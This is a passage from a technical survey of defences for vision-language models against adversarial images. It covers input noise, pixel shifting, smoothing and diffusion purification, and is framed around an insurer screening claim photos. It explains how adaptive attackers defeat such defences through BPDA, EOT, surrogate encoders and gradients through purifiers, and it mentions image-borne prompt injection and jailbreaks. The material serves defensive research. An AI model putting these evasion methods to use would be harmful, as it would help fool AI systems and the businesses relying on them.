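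The same averaging also helps when the attacker can only guess how an image will be processed. Jia and colleagues optimise each image over several versions with different brightness and colour balance, because they don't know what a commercial provider does to an image before encoding it. Without these versions, the success rate on six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 67.5%, the largest loss from removing any single part of their attack.

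The other obstacle is a step such as rounding. Suppose the wrapper rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16, so that 116, 117 and 118 all become 112. Because small changes like these don't affect the output, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and PGD can't use it to choose how to change the image.

Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, gets around this. The attacker runs the real rounding step when he computes the model's answer. When he works backwards to find the gradient, he substitutes a smooth function that behaves roughly like the step. For a wrapper $g$ that is meant to leave ordinary pictures nearly unchanged, the obvious substitute is to pretend that it does nothing:

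$$\nabla_x L\big(g(x)\big) \approx \nabla_z L(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

In the rounding example, suppose the gradient at 112 indicates that a brighter value would help the attacker. He raises his 117 to 119, which still rounds to 112, and then to 121, which rounds to 128. His change of 4 in the photograph becomes a change of 16 after the wrapper's rounding.

Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced BPDA in 2018 and used it, along with EOT and a related technique, to attack defences newly accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine defences they examined appeared strong because their gradients were missing or misleading. The attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

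Neither method needs access to the protected model if the attacker has surrogates. A customer who learns how the insurer's wrapper operates can put a copy in front of his own open encoders and optimise through both:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\phi_m(R(I+\delta;\, r)),\, \phi_m(I^*)\big)\Big].$$

The attacker can check offline whether the image survives the wrapper. As in any transfer attack, whether it then fools the commercial model depends on how closely the surrogate models resemble that model's encoder.

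## Altering the image once before the model sees it

The wrapper that needs the fewest queries alters each photograph, for example by adding noise, shifting it a few pixels or compressing it, before making one call to the model. The defender trains nothing, so building the wrapper takes no queries. An attacker tunes an image to exact pixel values, so a change that hardly matters to an ordinary photograph can spoil that tuning.

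### Noise, and how much of it

Random noise helps only when it is much stronger than the attack. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, tested random noise on CLIP used as a classifier, which picks the label whose text vector best matches the image's vector. They attacked images from eight datasets with 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255, and accuracy fell from 76.1% to 0.01%. Adding random noise of up to 4/255 to every colour value gave no effective protection. Noise of up to 48/255 raised accuracy on the attacked images to 60.5%, and Gaussian noise with a similar spread raised it to 60.4%. The attacker in this test did not know about the noise.

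To find out why strength matters, they measured how far the noise moves the encoder's output, a distance they call drift:

$$\tau(x) = \big\| \phi(x) - \phi(x + \text{noise}) \big\|_2,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the vector that the encoder produces for image $x$. Under weak noise, attacked images drift slightly less than clean ones. As the noise gets stronger the order reverses, and attacked images drift much further.

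Their explanation is that a clean photograph sits in a broad region of vectors with similar meanings, so noise moves it without changing what it shows. The attack pushes the altered photograph into a small pocket outside that region, where weak noise leaves it but strong noise moves it out. The same reversal appears when they change the picture's colours or geometry, so the strength of the disturbance seems to matter more than its type. In adversarially trained encoders, attacked and clean images drift by similar amounts, which fits the explanation because that training is supposed to remove such pockets.

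Shifting an attacked image's features would not help if the new features were equally wrong. Malik and colleagues therefore compared the features of each attacked image in LLaVA, taken after the connector, with those of its clean original. As they increased the noise, the cosine similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.71, so the noise only partly restored the clean features. In their adversarially trained model, the similarity was about 0.95 at every noise level, which left little room for improvement.

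They also tested noise against an attacker who expects it. The attack, APGD-Ensemble with EOT, used a noise range that covered the defender's. Noise raised LLaVA's scores from almost zero to levels "comparable with robust models", with little loss on clean images. They give these scores only in a plot, and robust models' scores vary widely. For example, under the ensemble attack at 8/255, LLaVA averages 13.03 CIDEr with the FARE encoder, less than a third of its score with the encoder trained adversarially on web-scale data.

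Because the gain does not extend to a fully white-box adaptive attacker, Malik and colleagues recommend noise only as a practical black-box defence. They don't report how many noisy copies the EOT attack averaged at each step. If the number was small, the attacker had poor gradients and the defence looked better than it was.

Noise strong enough to help also reduces performance on clean images. In the classifier study, adding it to every picture lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% to about 65.5%. LLaVA seems to tolerate moderate noise better, but severe noise still degrades its performance. When Malik and colleagues raised Gaussian noise from the mildest to the most severe of five levels, LLaVA's COCO caption score fell by 33.88% and its VQAv2 accuracy by 19.17%. In the same test with JPEG compression, they fell by 10.66% and 10.35%.

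One way to reduce this drawback is to measure the drift first and add noise only to images that drift suspiciously far. Malik and colleagues found that this check leaves 90.34% of clean images unchanged. But it requires the encoder's vectors, which the insurer cannot get from a commercial model.

An earlier test of plain noise gave a much worse result. In *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked the open model InstructBLIP and lowered its VQA score from 75.95 to 24.88. Adding noise of up to 16/255 left the score at 24.80, and noise of up to 32/255 raised it only to 31.34. They did not test stronger noise, and slightly more might have been useful. Their attack also penalised large changes to the image without capping them, so some changes may have been too large for this much noise to disrupt.

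### Breaking the alignment with the patches

Shifting an image by a few pixels can disturb an attack without adding noise. In *SmoothShift*, Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) took an attacked image that had made LLaVA-1.5 answer wrongly and shifted it by three pixels, wrapping the pixels that left one edge around to the opposite edge. The model then answered correctly. When they shifted the image by fourteen pixels instead, the answer was still wrong.

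Fourteen pixels is the width of one of LLaVA's patches. The encoder begins by multiplying the pixel values in every patch by the same table of weights, $W$. If $x_p$ holds the clean values of patch $p$ and $\delta_p$ the attacker's changes, the result is

$$W(x_p + \delta_p) = W x_p + W \delta_p.$$

The attacker has chosen each entry of $\delta_p$ to suit the weight that will multiply it. LLaVA's input is exactly 24 patches wide, so a sideways shift of fourteen pixels moves every patch intact into the next position, along with its harmful term $W\delta_p$. After a shift of three pixels, each patch contains eleven columns of its old pixels and three from its neighbour, so every altered pixel is multiplied by a weight that the attacker did not plan for. The shift also changes the clean part of each patch, but the encoder handles this because it learned from photographs framed in many different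 ways.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on TextVQA with many shift sizes and three models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B. Most shifts weakened the attack considerably, while accuracy on clean images stayed fairly steady. The protection dropped sharply at shifts of one and two patch widths. These drops are good evidence for the alignment explanation, because if any disturbance of the image were enough, a shift of exactly one patch would work as well as slightly smaller or larger shifts.

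They also found that attacks get stronger with more iterations and smaller steps. The small differences this produces in the image grow from layer to layer in the encoder and persist in the language model. This suggested a second way to interfere, by blurring the fine pattern of the attack. Their defence, SmoothShift, does both in sequence:

$$\Phi(x) = T\big(S(x)\big).$$

The smoothing step $S$ replaces each colour value with an average of nearby values. For each image, the wrapper picks one of three filters at random:

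- A bilateral filter gives more weight to neighbours that are close by and similar in colour.
- A guided filter smooths flat areas heavily and detailed areas lightly.
- Local similarity averaging ignores any neighbour whose value differs by more than a threshold.

For example, if a pixel has the value 120, its neighbours are 116, 127 and 200, and the threshold is 10, local similarity averaging leaves out the 200 and averages the other three values to get 121. All three filters avoid mixing colours across a sharp edge, so outlines and lettering stay clearer than they would under an ordinary blur.

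The spatial step $T$ then shifts the image with wraparound, rotates it about its centre, or scales it up or down without changing the canvas size. The wrapper chooses the operation and its settings at random and sends the result to the model in a single call.

In the main test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attacker had the model's weights but did not know of the defence. Chen and colleagues averaged CIDEr scores on two caption sets with accuracy on two question sets. Without a defence, the average was 80.65 on clean images and 16.15 under APGD at 4/255. With SmoothShift, the averages were 78.97 and 70.08. Caption scores affect this average most because they are higher, but the separate results show the same pattern. On TextVQA, accuracy under attack rose from 10.92% to 42.42%, while clean accuracy fell from 48.61% to 45.78%. With the newer Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy under attack rose from 4.36% to 56.16%,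 while clean accuracy fell from 71.10% to 66.88%.

Most of the protection comes from the spatial step. On COCO at 4/255, smoothing alone raised the caption score from 14.95 to 65.30, the spatial step alone raised it to 93.95, and the two together reached 101.94.

The attack in these tests was weaker than it could have been. Although it ran up to five times per image with different reference answers, undefended LLaVA still scored 30.34% on VQAv2, close to the 28.40% that remained after Malik and colleagues' ordinary single run at the same budget. Their ensemble attack left only 0.52% on a version of LLaVA with the same encoder. SmoothShift's 69.78% on VQAv2 might therefore fall under a stronger attack, or it might hold up, since a more finely tuned attack could be easier to disrupt.

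### Compression, rounding and methods that need more access

Chen and colleagues ran several other defences on the same attacked images. Quantisation rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. Total variation minimisation looks for an image close to the original in which neighbouring pixels differ as little as possible. Frequency compression discards fine detail, much as JPEG does, though JPEG itself is not in the comparison. BaRT, a method from 2019, applies a random series of changes. A wrapper can apply all of these without using the model.

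The other four methods in the table below need access to the model's internals:

- F3-v3, the full version of F3, adds noise to a copy of the image and records which parts of it the language model attends to. It then uses gradients to adjust the original image until the attention matches.
- AOM averages the encoder's vectors for several noisy copies and moves the image's own vector towards the average.
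- TTC uses the encoder's gradients to push the image away from its current vector.
- ET3 adjusts the image to minimise a quantity computed from the model's logits, the raw scores that the model converts into token probabilities.

| Defence | Clean images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Possible with query access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.65 | 25.40 | 16.15 | – |
| Quantisation | 80.54 | 48.35 | 28.38 | Yes |
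| BaRT | 78.89 | 47.20 | 39.70 | Yes |
| Total variation minimisation | 79.80 | 63.66 | 55.84 | Yes |
| Frequency compression | 76.02 | 65.97 | 60.68 | Yes |
| SmoothShift | 78.97 | 73.50 | 70.08 | Yes |
| ET3 | 79.78 | 33.95 | 22.00 | No, needs logits |
| TTC | 78.43 | 44.92 | 29.14 | No, needs gradients |
| F3-v3 | 66.55 | 49.57 | 46.71 | No, needs attention and gradients |
| AOM | 78.82 | 67.41 | 61.47 | No, needs encoder features |

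According to *PDA* (2026), many test-time defences for vision-language models depend on gradients or internal representations, which limits their use with black-box models. In this comparison, the defender loses little without them. AOM, the best of the four, scores less than a point above frequency compression at 4/255 and well below SmoothShift. F3-v3 also does the most damage to clean images, and in Zhang and colleagues' own tests on InstructBLIP, answering with it took about four times as long as answering without a defence.

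The averages do not show how much a defence can reduce a model's ability to read text in images, which would matter to an insurer who needs number plates and odometer readings. Frequency compression lowered clean TextVQA accuracy from 48.61% to 35.69% on LLaVA and from 71.10% to 54.91% on Qwen3.5-4B. Total variation minimisation lowered it by only two to three points on each model.

The methods' scores differ more at larger budgets. Published transfer attacks on commercial models commonly use 16/255, and at that budget undefended LLaVA's COCO score was 2.66. Quantisation raised it to only 2.85, probably because many of the attacker's changes were large enough to survive the rounding. Total variation minimisation reached 41.55, frequency compression 73.05 and SmoothShift 83.47. At 32/255, total variation minimisation scored only 2.71, while frequency compression and SmoothShift still reached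 57.91 and 61.88.

*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) tests JPEG compression and random rotation against an attack that hides an instruction in an image through small pixel changes. The attack images were made using one version of the open model MiniGPT-4 and tested on that model and four others. After JPEG compression, the attack still succeeded on 4% to 8% of COCO images and 10% to 22% of ImageNet images, depending on the model. After random rotation, it succeeded on 4% to 12% of COCO images and 11% to 29% of ImageNet images. The attack was evidently strong, because under another defence, DPS, it succeeded on 82.52% of ImageNet images on the model used to make the attack images.

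### When the attacker expects the change

Chen and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker who know about SmoothShift. The first optimises the image for one shift. These images generally worked better when the wrapper used that shift than when it used another, so keeping the random choice secret has some value even if the method is public.

The second attacker uses EOT to optimise over many random settings at once. He takes exact gradients through most of the operations and uses BPDA only for local similarity averaging, where each neighbour is either included or excluded. This attack partly defeated SmoothShift on TextVQA. Chen and colleagues plot the resulting accuracy without printing the scores, but other scores they report give upper and lower limits. At 4/255, accuracy fell below the 42.42% that SmoothShift kept against an unaware attacker but stayed above the undefended model's 10.92%.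 At 2/255, the corresponding limits were 43.76% and 14.88%. Using more random settings per step generally lowered accuracy further, so an attacker with more computing time could probably reduce it more.

In the test, the attacker also gained nothing by retrying, because the wrapper kept the same random setting for an image through all five rounds of attack. The insurer could likewise keep the setting fixed when a customer resubmits a photograph, by computing it from the claim number and a secret key.

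The F3 paper compares simple alterations under an attack meant to be adaptive. Zhang and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes APGD, with a budget of 8/255 and EOT over ten random draws. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 76.19 on their clean images. Under attack, it scored 26.56 with super-resolution (a network that redraws the picture in finer detail), 33.02 with JPEG, 43.08 with random resizing and padding, and 60.23 with F3-v3. The order was the same on the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B.

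Random resizing did best among the alterations that a wrapper could make, perhaps because this attacker finds random operations harder to handle than fixed ones. All of these scores are probably too high, because Zhang and colleagues saved time by cutting the attack from its default of 100 steps and 20 draws to 20 steps and 10 draws. They also don't describe a way to get gradients through JPEG's rounding, and EOT alone does not provide one.

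### Closed models and their unknown grid

All of these tests used open models, where the defender can alter the image at the exact size the encoder receives. Chen and colleagues must have done this for LLaVA, because the protection dropped at exactly 14 and 28 pixels. A wrapper around a commercial model has to alter the image before sending it to the provider, which may then resize it.

Resizing can undo the effect of a shift. If the provider halves the width and height of a photograph, a shift of 56 pixels becomes a shift of 28, which is the patch width that Anthropic publishes for Claude. The patches then line up again, and the attack may still work.

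When the provider halves the image's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels into one, the spread of independent noise also falls by half. Noise of 48/255 then acts more like noise of 24/255, closer to the strengths at which Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit. The attacker can avoid the same loss by making his changes smooth, because averaging preserves changes that neighbouring pixels share.

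Resizing the image to the provider's limits before applying the defence avoids both problems only if the provider then leaves the image alone, which the insurer cannot check directly. Even with open models, it can be unclear how a defence will interact with resizing if the model accepts many image sizes. Zhang and colleagues did not test JPEG, super-resolution or random resizing on Qwen2.5-VL, which adjusts its resolution to each image, because nobody had yet worked out how to adapt these methods to it.

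Not knowing the patch grid is a smaller problem, because random shifts work well even if the assumed patch size is wrong. The patch sizes in providers' price lists may not match the encoder's own. Some open models cut 14-pixel patches and then merge each block of four into one token, so a 28-pixel unit in a price list could correspond to a 14-pixel grid. If the true patch width is 14 pixels and the wrapper draws its horizontal and vertical shifts separately from 0 to 27, both shifts will be multiples of 14 in only one image in 196 on average. At least one will be a multiple of 14 in about 14% of images, and the protection may be weaker for those.

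It is even less certain whether shifting works against transfer attacks at all. The white-box attacker in Chen and colleagues' main test tuned each image to one encoder's patches. The dishonest customer doesn't have the commercial model's encoder, so his images have no such alignment for a shift to disrupt. The transfer attacks described earlier fooled models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose published patch widths differ, so those attacks can't depend entirely on an exact fit to one grid. A three-pixel shift may be much less effective against them than it was on LLaVA.

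The insurer could test this by making a hundred attacked photographs with open encoders and sending each to the protected model twice, once unaltered and once through the wrapper. At the image price given earlier for Claude Opus 5.5, those 200 calls would cost about a dollar. To learn what a better-informed customer could do, the insurer would have to make a second set of photographs, optimising them through a copy of its own wrapper.

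## Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

Random noise strong enough to disrupt an attack also degrades the image. A wrapper can repair much of that damage with a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images by removing noise step by step. The wrapper adds noise to the incoming image, the diffusion model removes it, and the protected model receives only the result. Anyone can download a suitable diffusion model, so the defender doesn't need to query the protected model while building the wrapper and can manage with one call per answer. The main burden is computing time on the defender's own hardware.

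### DiffPure

To train a diffusion model, developers add noise to ordinary photographs at many strengths and teach a network to estimate what they added. The finished network can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new picture appears. DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, enters this process partway. It adds a measured amount of noise to the incoming image and runs the reverse process from there. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, write the first step as

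$$x(t) = \sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\,\epsilon, \qquad \alpha(t) = \exp\Big(-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds\Big).$$

Here $x$ is the incoming image and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise. The noise level $t$ runs from 0, which leaves the image unchanged, to 1, which leaves almost nothing but noise, and $\beta$ controls how fast the noise grows. Fu and colleagues increase $\beta$ linearly from 0.1 to 20 and run DiffPure at $t = 0.075$, a value from the original DiffPure paper, which makes $\alpha$ about 0.94. Diffusion models usually scale colours to run from −1 to 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 33 of the 255 colour steps, several times an attacker's limit of 4 or 8.

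The noise masks the fine pattern of the attack, while large shapes stay recognisable because they extend over many pixels. The reverse process then fills in the kind of detail that the diffusion model learned from its training photographs, without access to the original detail. It can produce convincing gravel under a car, but it may also turn a blurred digit on the number plate into a different digit.

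DiffPure works very well against attackers who do not know about it. Fu and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5 with a two-stage attack much like APGD-Ensemble. At 4/255, DiffPure raised the model's COCO caption score from 3.1 to 105.0, compared with 115.5 for the undefended model on clean images. It also raised accuracy on VQAv2 from zero to 66.0%, compared with 74.5% on clean images. Even at 16/255, the caption score was 100.0 with DiffPure but only 5.0 with a trainable form of JPEG compression.

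Purification works less well when the model has to read text in an image. On TextVQA, DiffPure lowered LLaVA's accuracy on clean images from 37.1% to 20.9%. Accuracy on attacked images was about the same, at 22.2%, so the purifier removed the attack's effect but also nearly half of the model's reading ability. In the F3 paper, Zhang and colleagues found that DiffPure also lowered accuracy on questions about clean ImageNet photographs, from 81.5% to 62.3%. They warn that a diffusion model trained on one kind of picture tends to distort others, such as faces, charts and documents. An insurer that receives scanned repair invoices along with photographs would have to treat the two differently.

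### How much noise to add

Adding more noise to the image removes more of the attack but also more of the picture. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) found this trade-off in ImageNet classifiers, where longer diffusion gave better robustness but lower clean accuracy. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, measured it on a multimodal language model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They showed the model a web-shop page with five product photographs and asked it to choose a named product. The attacker had the model's weights but did not know about the defence, and altered the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64/255, a visible change. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 43 of 60 pages.

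| Noise level $t$ | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Accuracy on attacked pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 points | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 points | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 points | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 points | 81.7% |

The best level depends on the attack, which the defender cannot know in advance. Fu and colleagues therefore designed DiffCAP to choose a level for each image. It adds noise in steps of 0.01 and runs an open CLIP encoder $\phi$ on the image after every step. It stops once two consecutive vectors are nearly the same,

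$$\cos\big(\phi(x(t+\Delta t)),\, \phi(x(t))\big) \ge \tau,$$

and then runs the reverse process. The threshold $\tau$ is 0.96. To find it, Fu and colleagues added noise to 100 pairs of clean and attacked images until the similarities for the two groups looked alike, and took the average. Five different CLIP encoders gave thresholds between 0.956 and 0.967. None of this requires the protected model, so DiffCAP qualifies as a black-box defence.

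DiffCAP did better than DiffPure on LLaVA, with a COCO score of 116.9 and a TextVQA accuracy of 28.9% at 4/255. It still reduced the model's accuracy in reading text on clean images by about a quarter. On MiniGPT-4, Fu and colleagues also ran AttackVLM, which pushes the model towards a caption the attacker chose. The transfer version raised the similarity between the model's reply and that caption from 0.419 to 0.730, and DiffCAP brought it down to 0.465. In a small jailbreak test, the model gave harmful replies to 16 of 40 prompts with a clean image, 24 with an attacked one and 14 with the attacked image cleaned.

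Some of DiffCAP's lead over DiffPure comes from the setting chosen for DiffPure. Under a 2/255 attack on COCO, DiffCAP scored 11.2 points higher than DiffPure at $t = 0.075$, but only 5.2 points higher than DiffPure at $t = 0.02$. Against a stronger attack, however, DiffPure did worse at $t = 0.02$ than at $t = 0.075$. DiffCAP is meant to solve this problem of the best setting changing with the strength of the attack.

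Fu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. It states that a classifier will most often give a noisy attacked image its original label once the standard deviation of the noise, $\sigma$, satisfies

$$\sigma > \frac{2\,\|\delta\|_2}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)}.$$

Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the length of the attacker's change as a vector, $p_1$ is a lower bound on how often the classifier labels the noisy clean image correctly, $p_2$ is an upper bound for any other label, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The theorem cannot explain the results above. An attacker who moves every colour value of a LLaVA-sized image by four steps makes a change 2,328 steps long. Even with $p_1$ at 99% and $p_2$ at 1%, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 1,000 steps, which is thirty times what DiffPure adds and too much for any classifier to recognise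 the picture. DiffCAP works with much less noise, for reasons the proof does not cover.

The stopping rule also has a weakness, because a stable vector does not show that the attack has gone. Malik and colleagues found that under weak noise, attacked images drift slightly less than clean ones. Fu and colleagues seem to have met the same problem, because for budgets above 4/255 they force DiffCAP to reach at least $t = 0.04$. In Lin and colleagues' web-shop test, DiffCAP with this minimum and a fixed level of 0.1 each lost 1.0 point on clean pages, but under attack DiffCAP kept 30.0% accuracy and the fixed level kept 51.7%. Lin and colleagues tried five versions of the stopping rule with different encoders and thresholds, and none kept more than 35.0%.

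SSNI, a purifier that estimates the right noise level from the image by another method, did badly on the same test. It kept 56.7%, while a fixed level with the same clean loss kept 75.0%. Lin and colleagues explain that a smooth, visible change resembles ordinary picture content, so SSNI's estimate hardly rises. They also tested Divide-and-Conquer (DC), which adds more noise to the regions that activate the model's image encoder most strongly. Their four-step version, DC-4, kept 87.5%. Without the map of active regions it kept 84.2%, a difference within the margin of error. This is useful to the insurer, who cannot see a commercial model's activations but can apply one noise level to the whole picture.

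### Image size and running time

Most public diffusion models work at a fixed size, often 256 by 256 pixels. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* describes a 2025 version of DiffPure for multimodal models that first resizes the picture to fit. BlueSuffix, a defence against jailbreaks, also uses DiffPure for its images. Lin and colleagues found that shrinking each picture to 256 by 256 pixels before running DC-4 lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy on clean TextVQA images by 35.7 points. When they instead cut the full-size picture into overlapping 256-pixel tiles, cleaned each tile and blended them together, accuracy fell by only 4.0 points. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, tiling still lowered accuracy by about 26 points, so it does not reliably protect small print.

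The 4.0-point figure is also optimistic for a defender who pays per call. Each run of the purifier uses fresh noise and gives a slightly different picture. Lin and colleagues reached 4.0 points by taking a vote among twenty cleaned copies; with a single copy, the loss averaged about 10.8 points. At the image price given earlier for Claude Opus 5.5, twenty calls would cost about ten cents per photograph. In the web-shop test, Lin and colleagues averaged the model's logits over four copies, which is impossible when a commercial interface returns only text.

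How much DiffPure slows a model down depends on how quickly the model answers. Fu and colleagues measured 2.3 seconds per image for DiffPure and 1.1 seconds for DiffCAP on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. In the F3 paper, Zhang and colleagues report that InstructBLIP-7B took 48.3 times as long to answer with DiffPure as without it in one measurement, and 57.6 times as long in another. These figures are compatible if InstructBLIP takes about a twentieth of a second to give a one-word answer. The relative delay would be much smaller for a commercial model that takes several seconds to reply. DiffPure needed 2.7 gigabytes of memory, so memory is not an obstacle.

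Running time depends mostly on the number of denoising steps and the size of the picture. Lin and colleagues found that the original 200-step version of DC took 63.7 seconds on a TextVQA photograph, while their four-step version took 1.4 seconds with nearly the same loss of clean accuracy. The four-step version took 1.05 seconds on a 960-by-540-pixel web page, which their layout covers with 15 tiles. A 1000-by-1000-pixel photograph needs 25 tiles, so it should take a little under two seconds on the same hardware. An insurer could accept that delay for one copy of each photograph, but twenty copies would take more than half a minute unless the insurer processed them in parallel.

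### Attacks that go through the purifier

An attacker who knows about a diffusion purifier can download the same model and include it in the optimisation. The early tests suggested this would not help much. They used small images and ordinary classifiers, mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255. *ADBM* (2024) gives DiffPure's originally reported accuracy under attack as 71.29%.

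Much of that robustness reflected the poor gradients used in the attacks. To compute the exact gradient through dozens of denoising steps, an attacker has to keep every step's intermediate results in memory. DiffPure's evaluation avoided this with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards to approximate the gradient. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, showed that working back through the steps directly produced stronger attacks, and that PGD combined with EOT beat the standard AutoAttack suite. Their protocol cut DiffPure's figure to 51.13%. *ADBM* used the full gradient with many random draws and more iterations, and lowered it to 45.83%. *DiffAttack* (2023) found a similar fall with a different attack, from 70.64% to 46.88%.

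In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found further errors in the code earlier studies had used to compute gradients. One common program rounded the time steps differently in the forward and backward passes. Kassis and colleagues also objected to judging an attack by a single purification. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already warned that single tests underestimate the danger from repeated submissions, each of which gets fresh noise. With corrected gradients and repeated tries, Kassis and colleagues brought robustness below 17.19%.

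Their last attack makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels. Independent noise largely averages out over a wide area, so it hides these changes poorly, and the denoiser preserves them as part of the scene. Robustness fell to about zero even when the defender took a majority vote over many purified copies. The attack limits how different the image looks to a person but sets no fixed limit per pixel, so this result is not directly comparable with the 8/255 figures. *TARO* (2026) repeated the attack on 64 CIFAR-10 images and found 0.0% robustness for a version of DiffPure, though a newer purifier did better in the same test.

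Kassis and colleagues argue that these attacks invalidate the basic justification for DiffPure, which is that the reverse process always produces something close to a natural image. The denoiser is a neural network, so an attacker with access to its gradients can steer its output.

It is less clear how far this carries over to multimodal language models. Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP against BPDA with EOT at 8/255, using 100 images per dataset. With DiffCAP, LLaVA's VQAv2 accuracy was 66.9% under attack and 69.9% on clean images. This is weak evidence of robustness. The attack computed gradients as if the purifier did nothing, which is a poor approximation for a process that regenerates the image, and averaged over only three random draws. On the open model OpenFlamingo, the COCO score was higher under BPDA with EOT (83.4) than under BPDA alone (79.9), although EOT should help the attacker.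 Even without a defense, LLaVA kept 23.4% accuracy on VQAv2 under plain APGD in this test, while the paper's main attack had reduced it to zero at half the perturbation budget.

Lin and colleagues ran a better test, in which the attacker computed exact gradients through every denoising step and optimised a separate perturbation for each web-shop page, again allowing visible changes of up to 64/255.

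| Defence | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker optimises through it |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| DiffCAP (20 pages) | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Fixed noise level of 0.2 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC-4 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4 with more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

These figures are upper limits. When Lin and colleagues ran the attack three times as long on 20 pages and added a restart, accuracy with the fixed noise level fell from 95% to 80%. Using eight random draws per step instead of two made little further difference. On ten pages, accuracy for DC-4 and the fixed level stayed between 70% and 80% at budgets of 8/255 to 24/255, so this attack needed large changes to do much damage. More noise clearly helped, but the strongest version lowered accuracy on clean pages by 5.3 points.

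In the same study, a median of 91% of a smooth perturbation's energy remained in the product photograph after DC-4 had cleaned the page. The model usually chose the right product anyway, so the purifier had disrupted the attack without removing it. Smooth attacks are dangerous partly because so much of the perturbation is left for an attacker who can optimise it.

The insurer's dishonest customer lacks the commercial model's gradients and would have to combine a public purifier with surrogate encoders. *PureProof*, a 2026 conference paper, describes such an attack and reports better results than earlier attacks against purified open and commercial models. The attack replaces the full reverse process with a single-step prediction, which keeps the gradients stable and easy to compute. An attacker can also make the adversarial image with a diffusion model, so that a purifier is more likely to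 treat the changes as natural. *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* describes a 2024 attack of this kind and tests it on LLaVA protected by DiffPure. After cleaning, replies to this attack had a similarity of 0.586 to the attacker's text, compared with 0.536 for the two conventional attacks. The difference is modest, and a similarity score alone does not show that the model still gave the answer the attacker wanted.

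### CoDefend's trained purifier

CoDefend pairs an image purifier with a text defence. Its purifier is a diffusion model that Zhu and colleagues trained on attacked images, whereas DiffPure's was trained without them. They started from InstructPix2Pix, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that edits a picture according to a written instruction. An autoencoder compresses the picture into a smaller array of numbers, called a latent. The diffusion model works on the latent instead of the pixels, and the autoencoder turns the result back into a picture.

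For training, they collected pairs of attacked images and their clean originals. They added noise to the latent of the clean image and taught the network to predict that noise, with the attacked image and an instruction as guides:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\Big[\big\|\epsilon - U_\theta\big(z_t,\, t,\, E(I_{\text{adv}}),\, c_T\big)\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent of the clean image at step $t$, $E(I_{\text{adv}})$ is the compressed attacked image, $c_T$ is the instruction to remove the adversarial noise and preserve the original details, and $U_\theta$ is the network. To lower this loss, the network must learn which features of the attacked image belong in the clean one. In deployment, the wrapper gives the model the customer's photograph as the guide, and the model generates a cleaned version.

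Fine-tuning InstructPix2Pix made its cleaned images more similar to the originals. Zhu and colleagues measured this similarity on 121 attacked images, using features from BLIP-2's image encoder. It was 0.50 for the standard model and 0.84 for the fine-tuned one.

Zhu and colleagues tested three models, BLIP, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, with four attacks. BARD and Transfer (the AttackVLM method) are targeted, while VLAttack and BSA (the image part of VLAttack) are untargeted. In the first experiment, they mixed images from all the attacks, trained on 80% and tested on the rest. The table gives VQA accuracy on attacked images.

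| Model and attack | No defence | DiffPure | CoDefend purifier | Purifier and prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, VLAttack | 52.17% | 52.17% | 60.87% | 65.22% |
| BLIP, BSA | 42.31% | 46.15% | 61.54% | 65.38% |
| BLIP, Transfer | 50.00% | 72.22% | 72.22% | 77.78% |
| BLIP-2, BARD | 31.25% | 46.88% | 62.50% | 65.63% |
| BLIP-2, Transfer | 35.48% | 41.94% | 45.16% | 54.84% |
| MiniGPT-4, BARD | 25.00% | 68.75% | 71.88% | 71.88% |
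| MiniGPT-4, Transfer | 58.06% | 70.97% | 70.97% | 70.97% |

If each answer is scored as right or wrong, the percentages imply test sets of only 18 to 32 images per row. For BLIP-2 under BARD, for example, the scores fit 10, 15, 20 and 21 correct answers out of 32. The purifier's lead over DiffPure in that row is five images, and the prefix adds one more.

In the second experiment, they trained only on BARD images and tested on all four attacks. The same arithmetic gives about 119 to 151 images for each of these rows.

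| Model and attack | No defence | DiffPure | CoDefend purifier | Purifier and prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, VLAttack | 50.42% | 44.54% | 58.82% | 50.42% |
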